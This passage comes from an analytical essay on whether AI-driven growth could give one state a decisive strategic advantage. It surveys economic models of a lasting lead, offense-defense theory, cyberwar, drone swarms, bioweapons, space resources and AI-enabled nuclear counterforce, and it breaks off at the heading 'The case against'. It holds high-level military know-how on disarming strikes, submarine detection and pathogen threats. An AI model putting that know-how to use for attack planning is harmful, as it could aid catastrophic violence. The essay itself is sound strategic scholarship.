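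A company would find it easier to coordinate its own actions, but it would start with much less capital. Davidson considers a firm that has a monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of physical capital, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. The firm's capital would have to double nine times to overtake everyone else's, or once a month if its monopoly lasted another nine months. He thinks this is unlikely but not impossible.

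Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, believes that Davidson overestimates diffusion. Leaks, spying and reverse engineering happen at human speed. If AI made one country's technology advance a hundred times faster than usual, engineers elsewhere would still need months or years to take apart a new product and learn to make it, and by then it would be obsolete. He also expects fewer leaks, because once AI systems do the research, few or no people will know the secrets and human spies will be unable to join the research teams. On this view, even a small country could outgrow the rest of the world with a big enough head start, provided nobody attacked or blockaded it.

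Davidson has replied that the copying countries would have AI as well. He sees no reason why AI that speeds up invention a hundredfold would speed up copying any less, since copiers start with more clues. He agrees that spying would decline, but thinks far more technology spreads through sales and publications than through spying.

Kokotajlo and Davidson were partly describing different situations. Kokotajlo was thinking of a period when one country has superintelligence and the others must rely on people or much weaker AI. Davidson accepts that a follower six months behind might then be too slow to catch up, but he expects the gap in AI quality to shrink once software progress levels off. If industrial growth still had years to run, followers could use that time to catch up. Kokotajlo expects the intelligence and industrial explosions to overlap, so the leader would already own most of the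 productive machinery by then. Nobody has observed either explosion, so both are guessing about the order in which they would happen.

### RAND's model of a lead that lasts

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) expresses this dispute as a set of equations. Tobias Sytsma, an economist at the American research organization RAND, uses the term decisive economic advantage for an early lead that keeps widening through economic feedback and that the follower has no realistic way to close.

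His model has a leader and a follower and tracks three gaps between them: the quality of their AI (*x*), how widely their economies use it (*z*), and how much hardware they have to run it on. All the gaps are logarithms of ratios, so zero means parity. The leader starts with an advantage that lasts between three months and two years and then fades. If hardware is plentiful and investment adjusts quickly, what happens next depends on two equations:

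d*x*/d*t* = *λₓx* + *βz*

d*z*/d*t* = *ρx* + *λ_z z*

Each *λ* is the rate at which one gap would change without the other's influence. If it is negative, the gap closes as the follower learns and imitates. At −0.14, for instance, half the gap disappears in about five years. The number *β* measures how much the leader's AI improves because more people use it, and *ρ* measures how much use grows because the AI is better. The lead erodes if *λₓ* + *λ_z* is negative and *λₓλ_z* is greater than *βρ*. If either condition fails, the lead grows.

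For example, let both gaps close at a rate of 0.2 a year, so that *λₓλ_z* is 0.04. If *β* and *ρ* are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the follower catches up. If they are both 0.3, their product is 0.09 and the lead widens, even though each gap would close on its own. Sytsma calls this a development flywheel. An intelligence explosion instead makes *λₓ* positive, so that better AI directly speeds up the leader's further progress.

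A shortage of chips, data centers or electricity slows the leader down, but it can also protect its lead. The leader earns more from AI, so it can buy more hardware, use AI more widely, learn more from that use and earn still more. If this process is strong enough, the follower stays too poor to buy enough hardware. In the model, slow investment delays the widening of the gap but does not prevent it when hardware is plentiful.

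Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn from wide ranges. In about 20 percent of them, the lead faded. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within twenty years, which requires its income to grow about 26 percentage points faster every year. In most of the remaining runs, the gap was widening but still small after twenty years, with the leader's income on average 30 percent higher than the follower's.

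These results can't be read as probabilities, because Sytsma drew *λₓ* evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, which built an intelligence explosion into about 62 percent of the runs. Roughly three-quarters of those runs reached the hundredfold gap. Only about one in twenty of the other runs did, nearly all through the reinvestment of income in hardware. In the model, a decisive economic lead is possible without an intelligence explosion, but it requires a fairly unusual combination of conditions.

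Sytsma also tested whether a follower could still prevent a hundredfold gap after the leader's income had reached five times its own, using a package of measures that slows the leader's research and hardware expansion. The strongest version prevented the gap in 93 percent of the cases that had been heading for one without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12 percent of those with an explosion. The follower would have to recognize whether it faced an explosion and, if so, act long before its position looked desperate. In a summary that shares the report's title, he puts the median time to a hundredfold gap at about ten years with an explosion and fourteen and a half without one.

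In the same summary, Sytsma argues that a country can close the gap in model quality and still fall behind in how widely it uses AI and how much hardware it owns. This is a response to the many people who took DeepSeek-R1 as proof that AI leads do not last. In January 2025, that Chinese model appeared to match leading American ones at a fraction of the cost. China could also be the one to gain a lead in use and hardware, since it has shown that it can build infrastructure and deploy technology on a large scale.

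The model leaves out much that might help a follower, including third countries, alliances and trade in goods. In the real world, the leader's companies might sell the follower much of what it needed to catch up, as Davidson expects. The model also assumes that AI can replace human labor completely and that AI systems do what their operators intend.

### Resources in space

A lead that depends on growing faster may disappear when growth stops. If a country reached the final limits of technology while it had 90 percent of world output, the others would keep growing until they reached them too, and its share would fall. Davidson's second argument is that the leader could prevent this by taking resources that nobody owns yet, above all in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that could collect most of the rest would have an economy so large that everything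 on Earth would be negligible in comparison.

If each country took space resources in proportion to its output, a leader with 90 percent of output would get 90 percent of the resources. Its share would not grow, but its temporary lead in technology would become a permanent lead in energy and materials, because countries that later copied its machines would find few resources left to claim.

Space resources could also make a country dominant, but only if it took nearly all of them. Davidson asks whether a country with 60 percent of world output could seize more than 90 percent of the solar system's resources, and leaves the question open. A first mover might do so if its machines could build copies of themselves from asteroids, because a head start of a few doublings would then give it most of the material. But other countries could see this coming and would have strong reasons to launch their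 own machines or interfere. The leader might try to reassure them by promising to respect their sovereignty on Earth.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from claiming sovereignty over the Moon or other celestial bodies, but it does not clearly forbid them from extracting and keeping materials. Since 2015, American law has allowed companies to own what they extract. A country could therefore acquire most of the solar system's usable resources without formally annexing anything.

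### Turning output into power

Davidson does not address military questions, and Sytsma takes no position on whether economic dominance leads to political or military dominance. The last premise therefore needs separate support, and historical evidence supports it only partly. According to the economic historian Angus Maddison, China produced about a third of the world's output in 1820 and Britain about a twentieth, yet Britain defeated China in the First Opium War about twenty years later. Most Chinese output was food for a very large population, and the government could not turn it into steamships and modern artillery.

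An AI-driven economy could switch to arms production more easily, since the same robots could make either cars or missiles. Its military value would still depend on what it produced and where. If American companies owned the new factories in Germany, the German government could tax them or, in a crisis, seize them. A country that earned most of its income from software and services might be rich and still have to build an arms industry.

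A country with more resources would need time to turn them into weapons. American factories built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944, after the government converted much of the economy to war production. Robots might make such a buildup much faster, but a rival could see new shipyards and missile plants going up and might act before they were finished.

Kokotajlo believes the technological gap would matter more than the number of weapons. If progress ran a hundred times faster than usual, a six-month lead would equal about fifty years of ordinary military development, and he thinks an army with that advantage could beat a much larger one. The comparison holds only if the leader has built and tested the new weapons and trained people or machines to use them. How much larger or more advanced its forces would have to be to win depends on whether the weapons of the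 time favor attack or defense.

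## What makes weapons favor the attacker

Glaser and Kaufmann's 1998 paper *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* defines the offense-defense balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If this ratio, *k*, is 3, an attacker has to spend $3 billion to overcome defenses worth $1 billion. When *k* is below 1, overcoming a defense costs less than providing it, and conditions are offense-dominant.

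### How large a share is enough

Let *s* be one state's share of the combined military resources of two rivals, so that the other state has 1 − *s*. If the first state puts everything into attacking and the second puts everything into defending, the first wins when *s* is greater than *k*(1 − *s*). This is the same as

*s* > *k*/(1 + *k*)

The threshold is 75 percent when *k* is 3, 50 percent when *k* is 1 and 33 percent when *k* is 0.5. In the opening example, one economy grows by 30 percent a year and the other by 3 percent. Leaving nuclear weapons aside, if military strength kept pace with output, the faster-growing state would pass the 75 percent threshold in just under five years. If *k* were 0.5, that state would already be past the 33 percent threshold on the first day, when the two economies are the same size.

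But whenever *k* is below 1, two equal powers can each overthrow the other, so both are vulnerable and neither has a DSA. To be safe as well as able to win, a state would also need defenses that could withstand everything its rival has, which would require 1/*k* times the rival's resources. Adding the *k* times needed for attack, it would need *k* + 1/*k* times the rival's resources in total.

| Cost ratio *k* | Share needed to overthrow the rival | Share needed to overthrow the rival and withstand its full attack |
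|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 77% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 71% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 91% |

Once *k* is below 1, cheaper attacks still lower the lead a state needs to win, but they raise the lead it needs to be safe. At a *k* of 0.1, a state would need about ten times its rival's resources to be safe, because even a much poorer rival could afford to overthrow it. A state with a smaller lead would have a DSA only if it could destroy the rival's forces before they were used, or if those forces could not reach it.

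In practice, *k* can take several values for the same two countries. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) points out that the balance depends on the attacker's aim, the form of conflict and who is fighting. For example, wrecking a country's power grid costs far less than occupying the country. The ratio can also change depending on whether it is measured in money, fighting strength or the harm a state suffers by paying for a war.

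Even the best-known estimate, an old military rule of thumb that an attacker on land needs three times the defender's force, is unreliable. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, mentions it as a sign that defense has historically had the advantage. But the rule concerns the place where the attacker tries to break through, and an attacker who chooses that place can have three times as many troops there without having more troops overall.

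In the Dupuy Institute's table of past engagements, attackers won more than half the time when they had 1 to 1.5 times the defender's force, and 83 percent of the time when they had 2.5 to 3 times. Commanders tend to attack when they expect to win, so these figures probably make attacking look easier than it is. The figures also compare the forces' sizes, not their costs.

### First strikes and missile shields

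A first-strike advantage is the benefit of attacking before the other side does. Jervis originally treated it as part of the offense-defense balance, but Glaser and Kaufmann separated the two, and most later authors have done the same. A first-strike advantage can exist without an offensive advantage, and the reverse is also true. In December 1941 Japan gained a great deal by striking first, sinking or damaging eight American battleships at Pearl Harbor in one morning, but it was still far too weak to defeat the United States. Nuclear missiles on submarines favor the attacker, because destroying a city with them costs much less than protecting it. But a country gains little by firing them first if the other side's submarines survive to fire back.

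A weapon's purpose also doesn't determine whether it favors the attacker. Forts can help an attacker by letting a few troops hold one border while the rest of the army attacks across another. In September 1939, Germany's western fortifications helped it leave a weak force facing France while most of its army invaded Poland. Tanks can also help a defender counterattack. Glaser therefore judges a weapon by comparing a war in which both sides have it with a war in which neither does.

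Missile defense is the hardest case because it can reward striking first, even though interceptors are plainly defensive in purpose and can destroy missiles but not cities. Suppose a country has a shield that stops 80 percent of incoming warheads. If its rival fires 600 warheads first, 120 get through and the country is ruined. If the country instead carries out the first strike described earlier, the rival has only 30 warheads left to retaliate with, and six get through.

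Six nuclear explosions would still be a catastrophe. But the same shield that is nearly useless to a country that waits to be attacked is much more valuable to one that attacks first, so a rival has good reason to fear it. Partly for this reason, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty in 1972 to limit their missile defenses. The United States withdrew from it in 2002.

### Jervis's four worlds

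The danger of a favorable moment for attack also depends on whether governments can distinguish each other's offensive preparations from defensive ones. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Jervis combined this question with the offense-defense balance to describe four possible worlds.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **States cannot tell offensive from defensive preparations** | The most dangerous world. Even states that want no change arm heavily and may attack. | States still alarm each other, but each can usually protect itself without endangering the others. |
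| **States can tell them apart** | Aggression can pay, but a state preparing for it gives itself away. | The safest world. States can spend less on defense and more on other things. |

Defensive and offensive uses of AI are hard to distinguish, which would place the United States and China in the upper row. The balance between offense and defense would then determine whether they are in the most dangerous world or a safer one.

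In 1998 Stephen Van Evera argued that easy conquest causes war. When attacking is easy, states expand because they can and because they want more territory between themselves and their neighbors. They also become more secretive and less patient in negotiations. In his account, the balance between offense and defense depends on weapons, military doctrine, geography, alliances and the loyalty of a population. He also thought that leaders believe offense is dominant much more often than it is, and that this false belief can cause war too.

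His main example was 1914. European general staffs expected the side that attacked to win, probably quickly. Germany planned to defeat France in about six weeks and then turn on Russia, whose army it expected to mobilize slowly. Each government feared mobilizing too late, so once one army mobilized, little time remained for diplomacy. Then machine guns, artillery and barbed wire stopped the attackers, and the western front hardly moved for more than three years.

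Other scholars doubt that this mistake explains the war. Scott Sagan argues that alliances forced the powers to plan attacks. France, for example, could help Russia against Germany only by attacking. He also thinks the German plan came close to working. Keir Lieber later argued that German leaders had foreseen a long and bloody war and chose it anyway. If he is right, the generals may not have misjudged the balance so badly, and correcting their mistake might not have prevented the war.

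Lieber objects more broadly that technology rarely determines whether attack or defense has the advantage. In 1940 France had roughly as many tanks as Germany but was still defeated. Stephen Biddle makes the related argument that much depends on how armies use their weapons. In March 1918 German troops moved in small groups, used the ground for cover and coordinated closely with artillery. They advanced about forty miles in two weeks, after years in which attacks with broadly similar weapons had gained very little. The value of *k* had changed mainly because of tactics.

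These objections weaken any forecast based only on what a new weapon can do. The balance still matters, since an army's tactics affect the resources an attack requires. The objections also suggest that a government could not work out *k* for AI-enabled forces in advance and might go to war on a wrong estimate.

Maxwell Tabarrok has argued that the offense-defense balance seldom changes much, because the share of people killed in war shows no clear long-term trend despite enormous changes in technology. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* replies that deaths in conflict do not measure the balance. Nuclear weapons, for example, made it far cheaper to destroy cities than to defend them, but states with large arsenals have avoided fighting each other on a large scale.

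Making attack easier may not always make states worse off. James Fearon has suggested that it could make the results of wars less predictable, which might discourage cautious leaders from starting them. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how much to arm and then decide whether to attack. They do best when defense has a large advantage, because small forces are enough to deter an attack. They do worst when offense has a moderate advantage, because they need large forces to keep the peace and fight large wars if peace fails. When offense has a very large advantage, war is likely but tends to be smaller, quicker and less destructive, though this does little to reassure a government that expects a quick defeat to be permanent.

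### When both sides spend more

In the formula for the threshold share, *k* is constant, so if $3 million of attack overcomes $1 million of defense, $6 million should overcome $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this need not be true. An army can go around a wall that covers half a border, but a wall twice as long may stop the army. France built the strong fortifications of the Maginot Line along its border with Germany but did not extend them along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost. Germany attacked through Belgium and the neighboring countries. If both sides had had twice the resources, France might have closed the gap.

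Their clearest example concerns software. A zero day is a flaw that an attacker has found and the defender has not. Suppose a system contains *N* flaws, and each side finds one flaw for each unit of effort, independently of the other. If the attacker's effort is *A* and the defender's is *D*, and neither is greater than *N*, the attacker can expect to have

*A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*

zero days. Let *N* be 10. If both sides make an effort of 2, the attacker finds two flaws and the defender has missed eight in ten, so the attacker can expect 1.6 usable flaws. If both raise their effort to 5, the number rises to 2.5. If both raise it to 10, the defender has found everything and the number falls to zero. Equal increases in effort help the attacker up to a point and then help the defender.

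In this model, when both sides make an effort of 5, each can break into the other's system. If the leader makes an effort of 10 and its rival an effort of 2, the leader can expect eight usable flaws in the rival's system, while the rival has none in the leader's. A large enough lead therefore means that only the leader can break in.

The model leaves out the new flaws that programmers keep introducing. It also treats a flaw as harmless once the defender finds it, though many organizations take weeks or months to install a fix. On the other hand, automated tools may tend to find the same flaws, especially if both sides use similar AI, and Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this would help the defender.

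They find the same pattern in ground invasions. When both armies are small, the defender leaves gaps and the attacker can concentrate on them. As the armies grow, the defender can fill the front, and only so many attackers can usefully crowd into one place. In 1944 the Allies misled Germany about where they would land, so Germany spread its forces along the coast. With much larger armies on both sides, Germany could have guarded every likely beach more easily.

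Missile defense probably never reaches a point where more spending by both sides helps the defender. Suppose an interceptor has an 80 percent chance of stopping a missile. If an attacker fires 10 missiles at a warship and the ship fires 10 interceptors, two missiles get through on average, and if each side fires 100, 20 get through. Launching still more interceptors would not stop every missile, because the interceptors would get in each other's way.

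A much richer defender could do better by firing three interceptors at each missile. On average, fewer than one missile in 100 would then get through. This assumes that the interceptors fail independently, but a decoy that diverted one might divert all three.

These results matter for an industrial explosion because cheap robotic production could enormously increase the number of weapons on both sides. If only one side could produce on that scale, the difference in size between the two forces would matter as well as the size of each.

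### AI and cyber operations

Many officials and researchers believe that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace, although there is no consensus. Lohn collected nine arguments for this view and nine against it, and considered how better AI would affect each. An attacker needs only one way in and can choose the target and the time, while the defender has to keep its systems running and so cannot install every security fix right away. But the defender designs the network, can monitor it and can keep backups, and an attacker who gets past one barrier may face several others. Lohn concludes that AI would strengthen some of these arguments and weaken others, so no single answer applies to all of cyberspace.

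Even the present cost ratio is uncertain. Lohn notes that published estimates of the cost of an offensive cyber operation differ by a factor of about a million. This is partly because the term covers everything from simple fraud to years of work against one protected machine.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests the cyber capabilities of AI models. Such tests can show which attacks a model can carry out, but not the other half of the ratio, which is how much a prepared defender would have to spend to stop them.

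A cyberattack would also have to do a great deal of damage to overthrow a state. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, notes that no cyberattack has disabled an entire society, even in Ukraine, where Russia has had every reason to use whatever cyberweapons it has. He adds that even AGI would have no reliable way into a computer not connected to outside networks.

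The Stuxnet malware, which damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear facility, did get into such a system, probably on a USB drive. That operation took years to prepare and delayed Iran's program without ending it. Better AI might shorten the preparation, but somebody would still have to carry the malware inside or trick an employee into doing so. This exception therefore doesn't refute Weisiger's point that cyberwar can become more effective without leaving the enemy helpless.

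### Massed drones

Drones are cheap, so an army can afford to lose them. Garfinkel and Dafoe describe a proposed attack in which millions of small explosive drones converge on an aircraft carrier and its escorts. The defenders would run out of ammunition long before the attacker ran out of drones. On a smaller scale, American warships in the Red Sea in 2023 and 2024 fired missiles costing about $2 million each at Houthi drones that cost a small fraction as much.

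A defender could respond with its own swarm. Unlike interceptor missiles, drones can hover over one area, coordinate closely and attack several targets in turn, so enough of them might fill the air around a ship. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible but far from certain that growing swarms would first help the attacker and later the defender. Guns, jammers or other weapons might also stop an attacking swarm more cheaply than a second swarm would.

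Whether a weapon favors the attacker also depends on which side has to move. An invading army needs ships, trucks and supply depots, which are visible targets, so weapons that destroy them easily can help the defender. In *Revisiting the offense-defense balance*, Cogan and Panda argue that drones could help Taiwan by raising an invader's losses and disrupting its supplies. They say this depends on conditions including affordable purchases, factories that keep working under attack and a way to deal with the other side's drones.

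Ukraine's experience suggests that no drone advantage lasts long. Weisiger notes that both sides have responded with equipment ranging from targeted jamming to simple nets. Weapons there also do not survive long, so the rate at which factories replace them limits what even AGI could achieve. That limit would be much weaker for a state in the middle of an industrial explosion, because its production would be abundant. Weisiger also expects AI to strengthen prepared defenses, which could help a slower state hold its ground if it adopted the same technology in time.

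### Biological weapons

Offense dominance seems most likely in biology. A contagious disease spreads by itself, so infecting many people takes an attacker no more effort than infecting a few, while a defender has to protect everybody. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) consider whether developers with the best AI could protect society from people who use weaker models. These developers might find and repair cybersecurity flaws first, but Pilz and colleagues warn that even superior models might not be enough in biotechnology.

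In Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, the researcher Carl Shulman observes that designing a pathogen depends more on scientific skill than on physical equipment. If so, a state with a small share of the world's resources could threaten one with a much larger share. A lead in factories would protect the richer state only if it used them to make defenses such as air filters, protective equipment and rapidly produced vaccines.

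A pathogen is much less useful for domination because it cannot occupy territory or enforce obedience. It could also spread back to the attacker's own population. A state might protect its people by secretly immunizing them first, but vaccinating hundreds of millions would be hard to hide. Biological weapons therefore come closer to providing what Sotala calls a major strategic advantage, the ability to cause a catastrophe, than to providing a DSA.

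### Distant space

Control of resources in space could make one country's lead permanent, unless others could later take those resources by force. Shulman told Patel that distance should help the defender in a war beyond the solar system. Sending a force to another star at close to the speed of light would take enormous energy, and at that speed a collision with a grain of dust would cause an explosion. The attacker could deliver only limited material against a defender that already had a whole star system's worth.

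But a star releases its energy over billions of years, and the defender may be unable to use it any faster. An attacker might use a thousand years of one star's output to capture another star and hold it for a billion years. The attack would use a millionth of the energy it gained. Even if attacking took far more resources than defending, so that *k* was very large, a big enough attacker could find it worthwhile.

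The defender might be able to counter this by quickly extracting most of a star's usable energy, perhaps by putting the star into a black hole, and spending it on fighting, which would leave little for the attacker to capture. Shulman thought an interstellar attack would indeed be a heavy burden, but he found it hard to weigh all these factors without knowing future technology. He declined to say whether stars and galaxies would be too well protected to be worth attacking.

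## Whether AI could disarm a nuclear-armed rival

James Fearon argues in *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution* that a state that could easily overcome its rival's conventional defenses would still lack a DSA if the rival could respond by destroying the attacker's cities. The essay appears in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. Fearon compares a war without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the outcome. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a much poorer state can win if it cares more.

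Fearon uses North Korea as an example. The United States has a far larger economy and thousands more warheads, yet it can't safely invade North Korea and hasn't been able to stop it from developing nuclear weapons. In their 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy and Lalwani put the combined economic advantage of the United States and South Korea over North Korea at about a thousand to one.

Nuclear threats are hard to believe over smaller stakes, so they do not protect everything a state cares about. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) argues that if China won the AI race, the United States could still deter an invasion of its own territory, but probably not Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. The country leading in AI could therefore win wars in third countries while its rival's nuclear arsenal remained intact, but it would have to be able to disarm the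 rival to impose its will on it directly.

Strategists call an attack on an enemy's nuclear forces counterforce, and one that destroys all of them a splendid first strike. *The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) argues that technology was making such attacks more feasible even before today's AI. States have traditionally protected their arsenals by hardening them, for example in concrete silos, and by concealing them. According to the abstract of a talk Lieber gave at King's College London, more accurate missiles have undercut hardening, and better remote sensing has undercut concealment.

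An attacker already knows where the silos are. AI would have to help it find submarines, track mobile missiles, intercept whatever survived and disrupt the command system that would order retaliation.

### How certain an attacker would have to be

Suppose the defender has 100 launchers and the attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 100 is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 percent.

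| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance that none of the 100 survives | Average number of survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 5 |
| 99% | 37% | 1 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 0.1 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 0.01 |

Missile defense would make these requirements less strict. Suppose each surviving launcher fires one missile and the attacker intercepts 90 percent of missiles. With a 95 percent chance of destroying each launcher, the chance that nothing gets through rises from 0.6 percent to 61 percent. But if a submarine with 50 warheads survives, five get through on average, and the attacker has only about a 1 in 200 chance of stopping all 50.

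The table assumes that each launcher's survival is independent of the others'. But launchers may share a weakness. For example, they may all receive orders over the same radio network, and the attacker may have learned to locate them through it. If this method has a 99 percent chance of exposing every launcher and otherwise exposes none, the chance that none survives is 99 percent instead of 37 percent. The average number of survivors is still one, because there is a 1 percent chance that all 100 survive.

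Nuclear-armed states guard against a disarming strike by keeping several kinds of weapons. If an attacker needs three independent breakthroughs, against submarines, mobile missiles and command systems, and has a 90 percent chance of each, its chance of achieving all three is only 73 percent. If the attacker also relies on one AI system to tell real launchers from fakes, a decoy that fools the system once may fool it everywhere.

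### Finding submarines

Radar does not work through seawater, and only low-pitched sounds travel far in it, though the water distorts them. In February 2009 a British and a French submarine, both built to carry nuclear missiles, collided in the Atlantic because each was too quiet for the other to detect.

AI could help find submarines by combining signals that are too faint to be useful separately. Winter-Levy describes a system that would merge data from sonar, instruments that sense how a steel hull disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, and radar satellites that might pick up a submarine's wake. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), Pimpale proposes finding submarines with a dense constellation of such satellites, then following each one with underwater drones. He would add satellites with lasers, which he says can detect submarines down to 200 meters in clear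 weather. That depth is ambitious, since the lasers that aircraft use to map the seabed generally reach only a few tens of meters.

Today's underwater drones have limited endurance and can communicate secretly only over short distances, so watching even part of an ocean would take an enormous number of them. Some drones would have to operate in waters where the rival could remove them. The attacker would also need to destroy every submarine at almost the same moment, because a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy.

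The defender can play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers, jam sensors, or keep its submarines close to home, where its own forces can protect them. Fearon credits Andrew Lim with the suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could move missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, out of reach of enemy navies.

Submarines were less safe in the past. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at following Soviet ones, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. China could face a similar problem today, because it has only about six missile submarines and analysts consider them noisier than American ones. There is less reason to worry about the American fleet. Snyder and Pelopidas, in *New Era or New Error?* (2019), objected that Lieber and Press had given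 no technically valid basis for thinking it vulnerable. Winter-Levy also cites Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another twenty years.

### Tracking mobile missiles

Russia and China carry some of their missiles on large trucks. AI is well suited to looking for these trucks, because the United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. Developers could train image-recognition software on photographs of the trucks, which China displays in parades.

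A sighting of a mobile missile launcher goes out of date quickly. A truck moving at 30 miles an hour could be anywhere within five miles after ten minutes, an area of nearly 80 square miles. After twenty minutes the area is four times as large, although roads and terrain narrow it. In most public models of such an attack, the attacker bombards the whole area with nuclear warheads, so faster analysis would let it use far fewer. The attacker would still have to follow every launcher deep inside enemy territory and time the strikes to coincide with attacks on the submarines and silos.

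Many countermeasures are simple, and a state would not need AI as good as its rival's to use them. Lalwani mentions netting over roads and decoy trucks. In a crisis, the defender could also attack the satellites. Faster trucks would help too, since doubling their speed quadruples the area to search.

A surprise attack in peacetime would avoid much of the problem. Pimpale notes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that Russia and China usually keep their mobile launchers in garrisons, whose locations are known. The attacker would have to find only the few submarines at sea. The defender could reduce this vulnerability by keeping more mobile launchers and submarines on patrol all the time, but that is expensive and makes accidents more likely.

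### Intercepting the missiles that survive

The United States has 44 interceptors to defend its territory against long-range missiles, and Pimpale gives each a 55 percent chance of hitting its target. Firing four at each missile would stop it about 96 percent of the time if the interceptors failed independently, but the 44 interceptors would then cover only 11 missiles. Those missiles would travel at about twenty times the speed of sound and arrive in under half an hour.

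AI could predict the paths of incoming warheads faster and help engineers design lighter, cheaper interceptors. It might also get better at telling warheads from decoys, but this is hard because a light balloon travels through space the same way as a heavy warhead. An AI system would need realistic data on decoys to learn the difference, and rivals can hide their decoys or stage misleading tests.

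Interceptors could avoid the decoys by hitting missiles while their engines are still burning. This phase lasts only a few minutes, so the interceptors would have to be nearby, probably in orbit. At any moment, most of them would be over the wrong part of the world. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* puts the number of orbiting interceptors needed to reliably destroy one North Korean Hwasong-18 missile at more than 1,600.

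Pimpale thinks AI could make about 100,000 orbiting interceptors affordable. If 1,600 must be in orbit for each missile stopped, they could stop about 60 missiles launched together from one area. China has built more than 300 silos in three fields, an average of more than 100 per field. Interceptors could also attack missiles later in flight, but they would then have to distinguish warheads from decoys.

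Even a perfect missile shield would leave other ways to deliver a bomb. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to travel thousands of miles, and Fearon thinks American missile defenses were part of the reason. He suggests that a state could also smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's territory in advance, the way traffickers smuggle drugs. This would be a desperate measure, since the rival might find the devices and treat them as an act of war.

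### Disrupting command and control

To retaliate, a state has to detect the attack, decide how to respond and get orders to its forces. The United States uses more than 150 systems for these tasks, from warning satellites to airborne command posts. Winter-Levy thinks a cyberattack is the most plausible way for AI to disrupt these systems, and the hardest to assess, because governments keep the details secret.

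The attacker would only have to shut the network down briefly. Some states plan to launch on warning, which means firing their missiles before the enemy's arrive. Pimpale estimates that missiles from submarines near the coast could land in under ten minutes, while leaders would need at least fifteen to assess the attack and order a response. False data or an outage of a few minutes might be enough to keep them from launching their silo-based missiles in time.

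However, some command bunkers lie 700 meters underground, where even a direct nuclear hit might not destroy them. Defenders also isolate important networks from the internet and use several kinds of software, so exploiting a single flaw is unlikely to disable everything. An intruder would probably need to stay hidden in the network until the day of the attack, and being discovered could start a war.

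Cutting leaders off from their nuclear forces might not prevent retaliation. British missile submarines carry a letter from the prime minister telling the commander what to do if Britain has been destroyed. During the Cold War the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to make sure its missiles would be launched even if its leaders were dead.

### The case for expecting a disarming strike

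All these limits look weaker if AI speeds up military research by decades and factories can build what it designs. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage "even against nuclear deterrents". He expects better sensors to find the quietest submarines, and millions or billions of mouse-sized drones to enter a rival's territory undetected and sabotage its weapons. After an industrial explosion, robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile, enough to shoot at any decoys the rival added.

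His historical model is the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with a technological lead of twenty to thirty years defeated the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000. He also mentions Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when Israel and its partners reportedly intercepted 99 percent of about 300 drones and missiles. Both examples show what better technology can do, but neither involved nuclear weapons. Intercepting 99 percent of 300 nuclear warheads would still have let three through.

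Pimpale's case requires less dramatic progress. He thinks disarming strikes have been infeasible mainly because they cost too much. He expects that by the mid-2030s AI will do most of the intellectual work of developing and producing military hardware, which could cut the hardware's cost by a factor of ten. His forecast does not depend on superintelligent AI or better robots. Only the United States and China could plausibly attempt such a strike.

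He illustrates the argument with an interceptor that costs $10 million and a missile that costs $1 million. At those prices, the rival can always defeat the shield by building more missiles. If the leader's AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's costs stayed the same, the shield would win.

This example needs a hundredfold reduction in cost, because a tenfold one would only make the interceptor as expensive as the missile. AI may not be able to achieve even a tenfold reduction without automating physical work. Pimpale cites the financial accounts of the American rocket companies Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spend between half and two-thirds of their money on research, sales and administration. If AI did all of that work for free, their costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from production and purchased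 parts.

Pimpale has some evidence that space hardware could become much cheaper. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 even though its parts may cost only a few thousand, because a small number of customers must cover the cost of design and testing. Large orders would bring such prices down too. His numbers support a large fall in cost, but not yet one large enough to reverse the balance between missiles and shields.

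### The case against

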